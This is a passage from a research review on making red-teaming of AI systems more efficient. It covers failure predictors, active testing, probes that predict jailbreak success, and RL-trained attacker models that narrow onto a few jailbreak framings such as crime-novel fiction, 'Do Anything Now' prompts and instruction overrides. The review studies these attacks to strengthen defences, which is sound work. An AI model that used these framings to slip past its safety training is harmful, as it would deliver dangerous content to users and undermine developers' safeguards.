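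On all four datasets, the method outperformed random selection, selection of the least confident predictions, and two methods that selected the inputs least similar to the training data. Its grouping step contributed to this advantage. Measured by entropy, errors were 32% to 37% more concentrated in a few groups than when the same inputs were shuffled at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues state two assumptions, that confident errors cluster together and that the available features can distinguish them. If the second assumption fails, they write, no learned search will beat a blind one. They removed whole subgroups from the training data, which makes the first assumption likely to hold.

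Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) describe another problem with the 65% threshold in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*. A classifier with accurate confidence scores is wrong on 30% of the predictions it makes at 70% confidence, so even a random search above the threshold will find errors. They therefore divide the number of errors found by the number the confidence scores predict. A ratio of one means the search did no better than chance. Their objection barely applies to the errors that paid workers found at 100% confidence, because the scores predict no errors there.

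### Rewarding coverage instead of errors

Lakkaraju and colleagues' reward counts repeated errors in full, as an attack success rate does. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, make this criticism and add that the reward doesn't account for how well the errors show the extent of a blind spot, or for how common similar inputs are. Under this reward, once the bandit finds a group with many errors, it does best by staying there. In Bansal and Weld's photograph test, the first five errors found by the best bandit policy looked nearly identical, and most showed tabby cats near a cage.

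Bansal and Weld propose a reward for the whole set of errors found:

U = Σₓ c(x) · max_q s(x, q).

The sum runs over all inputs x in the test set, c(x) is the classifier's confidence on x, and s(x, q) is the similarity between x and an error q that the search has found. Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls exponentially with distance. A new error adds coverage only for inputs that are more similar to it than to any earlier error, so a near-copy of an earlier error adds almost nothing. At each step, the search multiplies each input's estimated chance of being an error by the coverage it would add, and picks the input with the highest product.

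By this measure, the new method scored between 24% and 46% higher than the bandit on the four datasets. It reached 48% to 74% of the score a greedy search could achieve if given the location of every error in advance. The comparison with the bandit favours the new method, because the bandit was designed to maximise something else.

The measure would also need changes before it suited red-teaming. By design, it gives more credit for errors in crowded regions, which would steer a search away from rare but catastrophic failures. It also depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Bansal and Weld compared raw pixels or the words in each text, so the same trick in different words would count as new coverage.

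### Active selection against random selection

Learned selection does not reliably beat random selection even at choosing training data, its original purpose. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) compared the two on four text-classification datasets, with three kinds of model and two sizes of training set. Models trained on examples they had selected by uncertainty were more accurate than models trained on random examples in 17 of 24 comparisons. When a different kind of model had selected the examples, this fell to 20 of 48. Most differences were small, but in all four that exceeded two percentage points, a model trained on another model's selections was less accurate than one trained on random examples. On two datasets for finding names in text, active selection always matched or beat random selection, whichever model selected the examples.

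A red team faces the same problem when it reuses a predictor, or a collection of successful attacks, on a new version of the target. Lowell and colleagues also point out that practitioners cannot know in advance which selection rule will work on their data. Finding out requires labeling a random sample, which active learning was meant to avoid.

*Active testing* applies the same idea to measuring a finished model. A surrogate model that takes little compute helps choose which inputs to label, and importance weights correct for the uneven selection. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 models from 2023 on four classification tasks. It typically reduced the error in the estimated loss by 32% compared with random testing, and it worked even with a surrogate a tenth of the target's size. Berrada and colleagues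 also estimated the size of this error from a single run. After the first 100 labels, their 95% confidence intervals were right about 94% of the time in most runs, so guided estimates need not appear more precise than they are.

The method failed in one case, when the surrogate was as large as the target and the data contained wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the target had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. The method probably failed because the search rarely chooses inputs on which the surrogate and target confidently agree, so these inputs get large weights. If the label contradicts both models, the loss is large too. A real failure that the surrogate shared with the target would have the same effect.

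*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended active testing to models that write out their answers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Importance weighting did not beat random testing on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate was often confident on questions where the target was not, so the search seldom chose those questions and gave them very large weights when it did.

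Liu and colleagues replaced the weights on individual questions with a simpler scheme. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then samples at random within each group. On average, this took 22.9% fewer labels than random testing to reach the same precision.

The scheme relies very little on the surrogate. A group's share of the labels is proportional to its size multiplied by (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where p is the average agreement among the surrogate's answers. Since the square root cannot exceed 0.5, no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be tested as any other. By contrast, in the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar failures, the p·f search tested an input from F 5,000 times as often as an equally common input from U. The scheme is therefore unlikely to create a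 blind spot, but also unlikely to find a rare failure much sooner than random testing would.

### Where red-teaming differs

The goal of active learning is a classifier that is accurate overall, so overlooking a small group matters little. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, this oversight raised the error rate by 2.5 percentage points. But a red team may be looking for a failure that is unacceptable even if it occurs once in a million uses.

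Uncertainty sampling has some tendency to leave a region after sampling it, because the new labels usually reduce the model's uncertainty there. A search for the highest predicted failure has no such tendency, since each failure it finds confirms that the region is dangerous. Missed clusters could therefore be a worse problem in red-teaming than in the experiments with uncertainty sampling, as the bandit's near-identical cats suggest. But a single recorded failure can alert a red team to a new failure mode, whereas a learner needs enough examples to classify a whole group correctly.

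The biggest difference from red-teaming is that every overlooked group in these experiments was present among the unlabelled examples, so random sampling would eventually have reached it. An attacker model writes its own inputs, so if it never writes a certain kind of attack, sampling its output more evenly will not find one.

People can write or look for inputs that no pool contains. The workers in *Beat the Machine* could search the whole web. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) describes a more directed method, which summarises a classifier's confident predictions as simple rules and challenges people to contradict them. People can also give a learner its first examples of something rare. In *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues simulated users who could search a collection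 by keyword while a classifier was learning from it. The searches supplied relevant documents without making the classifier worse on other text, and they helped most when relevant documents were scarce. However, examples chosen to improve the classifier no longer gave an unbiased estimate of its performance. A red team could seed a failure predictor with human-written attacks in the same way, but only if someone had already thought of the kind of failure they expose.

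## Experiments with classifiers that predict where a system fails

The clearest evidence that a failure predictor can reduce the number of tests needed comes from Uesato and colleagues, who tried one on two simulated agents. One agent drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if the head dropped below 70 centimetres. The search could vary only the starting conditions of each episode, which were the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid.

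The finished agents failed too rarely to provide training data for the predictor, and collecting enough of the humanoid's falls would have taken far more resources than training it. Uesato and colleagues instead used records from each agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. They dropped the earliest episodes, in which failures were very frequent, and kept the last 150,000 for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. The predictor's inputs were the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so testers could set the training stage and noise to match the finished agent.

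Failures of earlier agents should help predict where the finished agent will fail. Suppose, as a simple case, that the chance of failure is g(x)·h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. An earlier agent that fails a hundred times as often supplies a hundred times as many failures for learning g. The predictor may still get h wrong for the finished agent, but that error multiplies every score by the same factor, so the search picks the same tests as it would with the correct h.

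| Task | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: tests to find a first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: tests to find a first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: tests to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: tests to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give medians over five agents. The other two give the number of tests needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true rate. The predictor saved far more time than it took to train. Finding a driving failure took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours, and the guided search was still 27 times faster when the five minutes of training were included.

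Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, which left no basis for choosing among those 36. The agent selected using guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

They compared the predictor with a simpler method that replays the starting conditions that caused failures during training, most recent first. For the humanoid, replay typically found a failure after about 10,000 tests, far fewer than random testing needed. But one of the five agents had learned to handle every old failure while still failing elsewhere, so replay found nothing and the search fell back on random testing. In the worst case, replay took about 220,000 tests, more than random testing needed for any of the five agents. The predictor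 avoided this problem because it could generalise from old failures to similar conditions that the agent had never met.

### What accurate estimates say about coverage

The number of tests to a first failure doesn't measure how varied the failures are. When Uesato and colleagues chose the highest-scoring condition from batches ten times larger, the median fell to 3 tests for driving and 11 for the humanoid. Relying more heavily on the predictor found a first failure in fewer tests, but it could have done so even if every failure had come from the same kind of track.

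Their evidence of good coverage is that the estimated failure rates are accurate to within a factor of three, which is a loose standard. A search could miss failure modes that hold almost two thirds of the total failure probability and still meet it, provided it measured the rest perfectly.

Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison with stricter and looser standards, and the guided estimates were better than random ones at each. However, they estimated the true failure rates from very long runs of random testing, with an uncertainty of up to 5% for driving and 20% for the humanoid. Comparing the guided estimates with those rates therefore could not reveal a missed failure mode if its share of all failures was smaller than that uncertainty. They also did not sort the failures into kinds, so we cannot tell from the experiments whether the predictor neglected any.

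Uesato and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk. By their own reasoning about g and h, this does little to protect against scores that are too low, because doubling every score doesn't change which conditions are tested. Overestimation helps only if it is greater for the neglected conditions than for the familiar ones.

The humanoid predictor tends to score unfamiliar poses near one half, which is a better safeguard, but the driving predictor, an ordinary small neural network, lacked this tendency. The remaining safeguard, running random tests alongside the guided ones, protects the estimate more than it helps find rare failure modes.

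The experiments were also an easy test of generalisation in one respect, because the humanoid's starting poses always came from the same distribution. Only the agent changed between training the predictor and using it, whereas a red team often needs predictions for new kinds of input as well.

### Learning from the target's own replies

With language models, the predictor can learn from the current target during the search. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) first tests random prompts from a large pool. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each untested prompt's score from the scores of similar prompts and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The search favours prompts that are likely to score highly or whose scores are uncertain, and penalises wording that resembles earlier successes. A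 second version also replaces a few words in the chosen prompt.

Lee and colleagues tested BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, on a pool of a million prompts written by another language model. With 20,000 tests, random selection drew offensive replies to 0.8% of prompts. Guided selection raised this to 10.3%, and guided editing to 39.1%. The gains were proportionally smaller in a pool of dialogues designed to provoke chatbots, where the rates were 25.2% for random selection, 50.2% for guided selection and 65.2% for guided editing.

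In one experiment, the task was to find prompts that GPT-3 would continue with toxic text. Random selection produced toxic continuations 34.1% of the time. Selecting the most toxic prompts, on the plausible assumption that they would lead to toxic continuations, did worse, at 24.0%. The predictor that learned from GPT-3's replies reached 50.6%.

Lee and colleagues also removed every offensive prompt from the BlenderBot pool, leaving only failures that an obvious filter would not catch. With versions of the method that also took each prompt's offensiveness into account, the success rate fell from 12.4% to 6.4% for guided selection and from 41.2% to 15.6% for guided editing. Random selection had a success rate of 0.6%, so guidance still helped find the less obvious failures. But the predictor had learned from tests in the filtered pool, so this result does not show that it could have predicted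 those failures from the offensive prompts alone.

The successes from guided selection shared slightly fewer words and short phrases with one another than those from random selection did. This is evidence against simple repetition, but Lee and colleagues did not count kinds of failure, so the coverage of their search is unknown.

### Treating unfamiliarity as a warning

A predictor need not learn from failures. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting how well a robot arm will pick up objects in conditions it has not encountered. Testers choose a change, such as blue lighting or a laptop on the table, and an image-editing model adds it to photographs from the robot's cameras. The method then measures how far each edited image is from ordinary ones in the robot's internal representation.

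If this distance exceeds a threshold, the method counts the image as an anomaly. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of anomalies among ordinary images matches the robot's ordinary failure rate. The method then predicts the success rate in a new condition as one minus the share of anomalies among the edited images for that condition.

More than 500 trials on a real robot tested the predictions for two control systems in twelve conditions. The predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of 0.10 for the first system and 0.19 for the second. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put all the conditions in the right order, was 0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second. With only about 20 trials per condition for each system, chance could account for much of the error.

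Some of the results would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres reduced one system's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that the table's height would matter more.

This predictor has no past failures to learn from, so it cannot concentrate on familiar ones. Its blind spots are failures on inputs that look ordinary. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that looks the same but whose weight has changed. The search also covers only the changes that testers think to list at the start.

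### What happens when the predictor misses a defect

Researchers can measure the harm from a wrong prediction more directly in software testing, where they can check which known bugs a guided search misses. *Defect Prediction Guided Search-Based Software Testing* (Perera, Aleti and colleagues, 2020) used 434 real bugs from six Java projects. The predictor ranked each project's classes, the units that make up a Java program, by how likely they were to contain a bug. It gave higher scores to classes with recent changes, recent bug fixes and new authors. An automatic test generator then spent 90% of its time on the top half of the ranking and 10% on the bottom half.

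With an average of 15 seconds per class, guided testing found 151 bugs and unguided testing 134. This overall gain came with a loss among the classes that the predictor had ranked low:

| Predictor's ranking | Buggy classes | Guided time per class | Bug found in, guided | Bug found in, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 266 | 67 seconds | 96 | 69 |
| Next 40% | 186 | 16–21 seconds | 63 | 60 |
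| Bottom half | 59 | 2 seconds | 9 | 19 |

The predictor performed well, ranking 88% of the buggy classes in the top half. Among the other 12%, guidance halved the number found. The total still rose by 13%, so a developer looking only at that figure would miss this loss.

Over 20 runs, guided testing found 35 bugs that unguided testing never found, all in the top half of the ranking. Unguided testing found 14 that guided testing never found, including one in the charting library JFreeChart that appeared in all 20 unguided runs. The benefit of guidance also depended on a tight time limit. With twice as much time, guided testing found 171 bugs and unguided testing found 167, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

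Perera, Aleti and colleagues (2021), in *How good does a Defect Predictor need to be*, simulated predictors of different quality and had a test generator test only the code that the predictor marked as buggy. For every drop of five percentage points in recall (the share of buggy code that the predictor marks), the generator found an average of 7.5 fewer bugs out of 420. False alarms made almost no difference, even when a quarter of the marked code was clean. They therefore recommend accepting more false alarms to gain recall, and always generating some tests for code that the predictor marks as clean.

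Bugs that spread across several methods (small blocks of code) were harder to miss, because the predictor had several chances to mark one of the methods. When the predictor's recall fell from 100% to 75%, the share of bugs for which the generator wrote no tests was 24.7% for bugs confined to a single method and only 4.5% for those that spread across several. A failure mode that many different inputs can trigger should be similarly hard for a red team to overlook.

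The simulation probably understates the danger of blind spots, because it chose the missed code at random, whereas a real predictor's mistakes depend on what it has learned. The predictor in the 2020 study would tend to give low scores to bugs in code that nobody had touched for years, however often the testers ran it.

### Predictors tested on kinds of attack they have not seen

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) withheld a known kind of failure from the predictor and then checked whether it could recognise it, which none of the studies above did. The paper examined jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests despite its safety training. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tried the resulting prompts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A judge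 model recorded which attacks succeeded.

Kirch and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes used the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply, to predict whether an attack would succeed. Successes and failures were equally common in the data, so guessing would be right half the time. On new examples of the attack methods in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

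For each of the ten most successful attack methods, the team also trained probes on data that excluded that method, then tested them on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, and only a small portion of the probes exceeded 80%. The exception was a Mistral model, on which probes transferred consistently better. Kirch and colleagues describe this model as lacking safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attack methods work through different features of the prompt and that successful jailbreaks share no single internal signal.

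This was a fairly easy test because the team had applied every method to the same 300 requests, so the probe's training data often included the harmful request even though the attack method was new. A search guided by a probe that does worse than guessing could avoid the attacks most likely to succeed.

Accuracy alone does not show how badly such a search would do, because accuracy depends on the cut-off between predicted success and predicted failure. Suppose a probe gives low scores to every prompt that uses an unfamiliar method, but still scores the successful ones slightly higher than the rest. Its accuracy on these prompts would be about 50%, yet it could help a red team that had already decided to test the method choose the best prompts. But if the red team ranked these prompts together with familiar attacks, they would all rank too low to be tested.

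AUROC, a measure that does not depend on a cut-off, is the chance that a classifier puts a random pair of examples, one from each class, in the right order. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that classifiers reading a model's internal activity scored about 0.98 on familiar data. On a Japanese test set, however, a classifier built from decision trees scored 0.228, and linear classifiers scored between 0.01 and 0.08. The tree-based classifier therefore put most pairs in the wrong order, and the linear ones nearly all, so the problem can be much more serious than a badly placed cut-off.

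The amount of information given to the classifier also mattered. When it used only 20 randomly chosen attention heads (components of the model that combine information from different parts of a text), its AUROC in the worst of nine unfamiliar domains averaged 0.60, which is weak but better than a reversed ranking. Larger classifiers may have used their additional features to learn more patterns that held only in the training data.

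Other experiments find that the ranking of scores holds up better than their absolute values. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for malicious intent on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for every dataset. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the best type of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. Yet all five types failed badly on some datasets, with accuracy below 3% on one of them. The paper attributes these failures to a shift in the whole scale of the scores on unfamiliar data. Detecting malicious intent is different from predicting whether an attack will succeed, since the target may refuse a malicious prompt, but a similar shift in a failure predictor could push a whole unfamiliar category to the bottom of a red team's list.

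### When a predictor generalises

Predictions carry over best between failures that share a cause. Majumdar and colleagues retrained one robot system on about 300 new examples from the three conditions with the worst predictions, which were blue lighting, a blue table background and a changed table height. Success rates rose two- to fivefold under other colours of light and background, for which they had collected no new examples. This suggests that the robot was generally sensitive to changes in colour, so a predictor trained on failures under blue light could reasonably predict failures under red light. Kirch and colleagues found much less in common among jailbreak methods.

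Some forms of vulnerability extend across categories of attack. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers by how similarly they behaved on a set of prompts. Similarities measured on one category of attack predicted the attack success rates of untested models in every other category. Harmless prompts worked about as well as harmful ones. One explanation is that some models are generally more cautious than others. A predictor that had learned only this could help a red team choose which model to test, but not which prompt to try on it.

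Closeness to the training data helps only if the predictor has learned the features that matter. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes that detect hidden instructions in the material an agent works with. In the usual evaluation, the standard probe had a median AUROC of 0.99 across six models. This fell to 0.87 when the researchers compared each attack with a clean copy of the same conversation, because the probe had partly learned to recognise the kinds of conversation that contained attacks. Adding such pairs to the training data raised the result to 0.98 in applications covered by that data. A red team could similarly train a failure predictor on pairs of nearly identical prompts where only one made the target fail.

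The target must also resemble the one that supplied the training data. Uesato and colleagues' predictor met this condition because it learned from earlier versions of the same agent in the same training run. Developers often change a target more selectively, by training it on the failures that a red team has found. The new version then differs most from the old one where the predictor's scores are highest. An outdated predictor will keep directing tests toward these repaired weaknesses, much as replay did with the humanoid, and its low scores will keep directing tests away from failures that nobody has found or fixed.

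## Experiments with attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker model can miss a kind of failure even when no separate predictor steers it, because training makes it write more prompts like those that have already worked. Perez and colleagues found evidence of this narrowing as early as 2022, when they compared several ways of generating questions for the same chatbot.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) | Unique three-word sequences |
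|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt, no learning | 3.7% | 42 | 71% |
| Prompt with earlier questions as examples | 7.7% | 44 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7% | 50 | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 52 | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79 | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 84 | 23% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 49 | 69% |

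Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with the other questions, so a higher score means more repetition. The KL weight is the share of the training objective given to the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned starting model, and the rest is given to the reward.

Lowering the KL weight from 0.40 to 0.35 caused most of the narrowing in the attacker's questions. It doubled the share of offensive replies and nearly halved the share of unique three-word sequences. At 0.30, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on asking what someone would do if they were invisible.

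The chatbot had many other weaknesses, and the half a million questions written without any learning had already drawn discriminatory jokes, insults and sexual remarks from it. Perez and colleagues did not count how many of these failures the most heavily trained attacker could still find, so their figures show repeated wording but do not measure the loss of coverage.

Training reduced variety much less at a KL weight of 0.40. That attacker drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human testers did, and its wording was almost as varied as theirs. About 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 14% of the attacker's, so each probably found some failures that the other missed.

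### Scoring each attack against its group

Many recent attackers learn through *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The attacker writes several attacks for the same goal, and the judge gives each one a reward r. Training then uses each attack's *advantage*, which compares its reward with the others in the group:

A = (r − r̄)/σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. An update raises the probability of the text in attacks with a positive advantage and lowers it for attacks with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change the probability of any token (a word or part of a word) by more than about 20% in one update, and a KL penalty discourages drift from the original model.

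Suppose an attacker trained with GRPO writes a group of 16 attacks, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If four attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so GRPO strongly reinforces an attack that works when the rest of its group fails. If all the attacks succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

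GRPO can discourage an attack that works, because it compares each attack's reward with the group average. For example, an attack that succeeds half the time has an expected advantage of about +0.58 in a group with an average success rate of 25%, so training makes it more common. If the attacker then finds something better and the average rises to 75%, the same attack has an expected advantage of about −0.58, and training makes it rarer even though the target is still as vulnerable to it.

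Training can also eliminate attacks that work just as well as the others. An ideal attacker with a KL penalty would keep two equally successful attacks in their original proportions, but *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* explains why real training can depart from this. A solution with a small early lead appears in more samples, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes more common. As another solution becomes rare, its chance of being sampled and its expected effect on training both approach zero.

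The paper tested this on tasks with several correct answers, such as colouring a graph or writing a short program. Training reduced the variety of correct answers in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods. In the most extreme case, a model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. The same feedback should operate on attacks, although these experiments did not involve red-teaming. If an attacker writes 1,536 attacks per round and one kind makes up 0.01% of its output, about 86% of rounds will contain none of that kind.

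### Strong attackers with few framings

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with a GRPO-based method called AdvGRPO, mostly against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their main measure was the share of harmful goals for which the target gave a harmful reply. Their best attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model that could adapt its messages over several turns, reached 90% on one set of test goals and 91% on another, up from about 60% on both before training. It also reached between 82% and 93% against three targets it had never attacked in training.

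The attacker's skill came from training, not just from a willingness to attack. Models that researchers had altered to stop refusing harmful requests were much weaker attackers, and several succeeded on less than 15% of the goals.

However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training narrowed their attackers to a few framings. An attacker limited to a single message almost always presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel, whatever the goal. The KL penalty did not prevent this, although its weight of 0.1 was far above the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. (GRPO rescales the rewards, so the two values are not strictly comparable.)

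Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on token entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The first adds a bonus to the training objective whenever entropy falls below a set level. They applied it to the first five tokens of each attack, which determine the attack's approach. At a maximum strength of 0.15, the bonus overwhelmed the rest of the objective and the attacks became incoherent.

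With a maximum strength of 0.1, the attacks remained readable, and the average distance between attacks on the same goal rose from 0.30 to 0.34. Attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker now wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but it still hid each request inside a harmless fictional or professional project.

The second remedy rescales each token's contribution to an update to keep overall entropy roughly constant. It left attack success and the distance between attacks almost unchanged, and the thriller framing remained dominant. An attacker can vary nearly every word of a story about a crime novelist and still test only one weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore expect better results from rewarding new strategies than from rewarding new words.

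A target trained against narrow attacks may also remain vulnerable to other kinds. In another experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter defender alongside its attacker. Training with the larger of two attackers cut the defender's failure rate on a general safety test from 23.7% to 1.7%. On a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which ask a chatbot to behave as if it had no rules, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%.

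Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow habits may explain this weakness, but they did not test this by training an otherwise identical defender against more varied attacks. They also report that AdvGame, a rival method that uses the same defender model, reduced the failure rate on these jailbreaks to 10.3%. Much better protection was therefore possible, but it is unclear from this comparison whether more varied attacks were the reason.

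### Measuring the loss of variety

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked this narrowing across three training runs. In each round of attacker training, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals. Its reward depended only on whether the judge recorded a success. The defender, a smaller open-weight model, was updated after every second attacker update, for a total of 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates per run. The attacker's instructions did not mention any strategies.

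After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other goals. An encoder turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Tava measured how far apart these lists were. Let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance between pairs of attacks on goal b after u updates. *Attack Diversity Retention* (ADR) is then

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0).

An ADR of 1 means attacks on the same goal are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.6 means they have lost 40% of their spread. ADR only compares attacks on the same goal, so an attacker cannot raise it by changing the subject from one goal to the next. Before training, Tava set 0.75 as the threshold for a loss of diversity.

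At the final checks, the three runs had ADR values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The attackers' first attempts succeeded on between 58% and 85% of the goals, up from between 0% and 4%. With eight attempts per goal, all three attackers eventually succeeded on all 26 goals. A red team that counted only the goals reached would have missed the narrowing.

Diversity did not fall steadily. In one run, ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In another, it reached 1.66 after the second update. After eight attacker updates, all three runs were still above 0.75, so researchers running a shorter experiment could have missed the problem or even concluded that training made attacks more varied.

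Tava also assigned each successful attack to one of seven kinds, according to which of seven short descriptions the encoder placed closest to it. The share that used hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, rose from 14% in the first three rounds to 63% in the last three. Each of these periods covered 13,824 attacks across the three runs, so the shares also give approximate numbers of successes:

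| Kind of attack | Share, first three rounds | Successes | Share, last three rounds | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 14.4% | 78 | 63.2% | 3,549 |
| Change of format | 53.2% | 288 | 15.7% | 882 |
| Overriding instructions | 16.8% | 91 | 7.7% | 432 |
| Harmless-looking context | 10.4% | 56 | 11.1% | 623 |
| Role play | 3.9% | 21 | 2.2% | 124 |
| Disguised wording | 0.6% | 3 | 0.1% | about 6 |
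| Claims of authority | 0.7% | 4 | 0.0% | 2 at most |

The narrowing looks less harmful when measured by the number of successes than by their shares. Attack success had risen about tenfold, so the trained attackers got more successes from the same number of attacks with every kind of attack except claims of authority, even though the defender had also been learning. Role play, for example, fell from 3.9% to 2.2% of successes but produced nearly six times as many successes as before.

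That exception may depend on the target and the attacker, since in Damianakis and Psounis's experiments Climbing the Hill used claims of authority in nearly all its successes.

Tava's three runs also ended with different mixes of successful attacks. After the last update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in the first run, 63% in the second and 32% in the third, where three other kinds remained common. A red team might therefore reach more failure modes by combining attackers from several runs. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* found a similar benefit outside red-teaming: the pooled answers of two different models covered more correct solutions than either model's answers alone.

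Sorting attacks into seven broad kinds can hide a good deal of narrowing within each kind. In one run, the mix of kinds became more even during training, but the average distance between attacks of the same kind on the same goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The labels and distances come from the same encoder, so they are not independent evidence.

### Looking for the cause

Tava ran a second study to find out where the narrowing begins. One possible cause was that the defender might learn to refuse most attacks, leaving the attacker with only a few that still worked. To test this, Tava trained one attacker alongside a defender as before and another against a frozen defender. A third attacker trained alongside a defender at half the usual learning rate.

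| Measure | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks with the most common opening, rounds 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |
| Success of attacks with that opening, rounds 19–24 | 62% | 60% | 33% |
| Success of all other attacks, rounds 19–24 | 52% | 47% | 23% |

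The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen, so the narrowing does not require a changing defender. By the end, the first two attackers had lost about the same amount of diversity. It is less certain how much the changing defender delayed the narrowing, because Tava ran each version only once. The first two versions had identical settings until the defender's first update, but their ADR values already differed by 0.16 by then.

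The narrowing probably begins with the successful attacks. In every update Tava examined from the three earlier runs, including the first, successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks on the same goals. Any method that reinforces successes therefore pulls the attacker towards a narrower set from the start.

Resembling an earlier success also gave a stable advantage of 13 to 14 percentage points in all three versions during the first 12 rounds, and this advantage did not shrink noticeably after a defender update. Each update took only about 12 optimisation steps, and more extensive training might have disrupted the pattern.

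Some evidence suggests that a defender does more good when it learns faster. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles throughout training. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its starting requests had little to do with them. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that when they trained only the attacker, GPT-Red became more specialised, doing better against its own defender but worse against unfamiliar ones. Training against several defenders made its attacks more diverse.

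Lowering the learning rate slowed both the attacker's loss of diversity and its improvement. When 40% to 50% of their attacks were succeeding, the attacker with the lower learning rate had an average ADR of 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the normal co-trained attacker. These averages come from very few checkpoints, but they don't suggest that a lower learning rate gives more diversity at the same success rate.

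Tava's explanation is that some attacks start with an advantage that the reward then amplifies. The experiments are consistent with this but do not prove it, because Tava did not vary the reward or measure how each update changed the probability of particular attacks. In the three earlier runs, a kind of attack that was overrepresented among successes in one round was hardly more likely to become more common in the next (rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01).

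### Attacks that still worked

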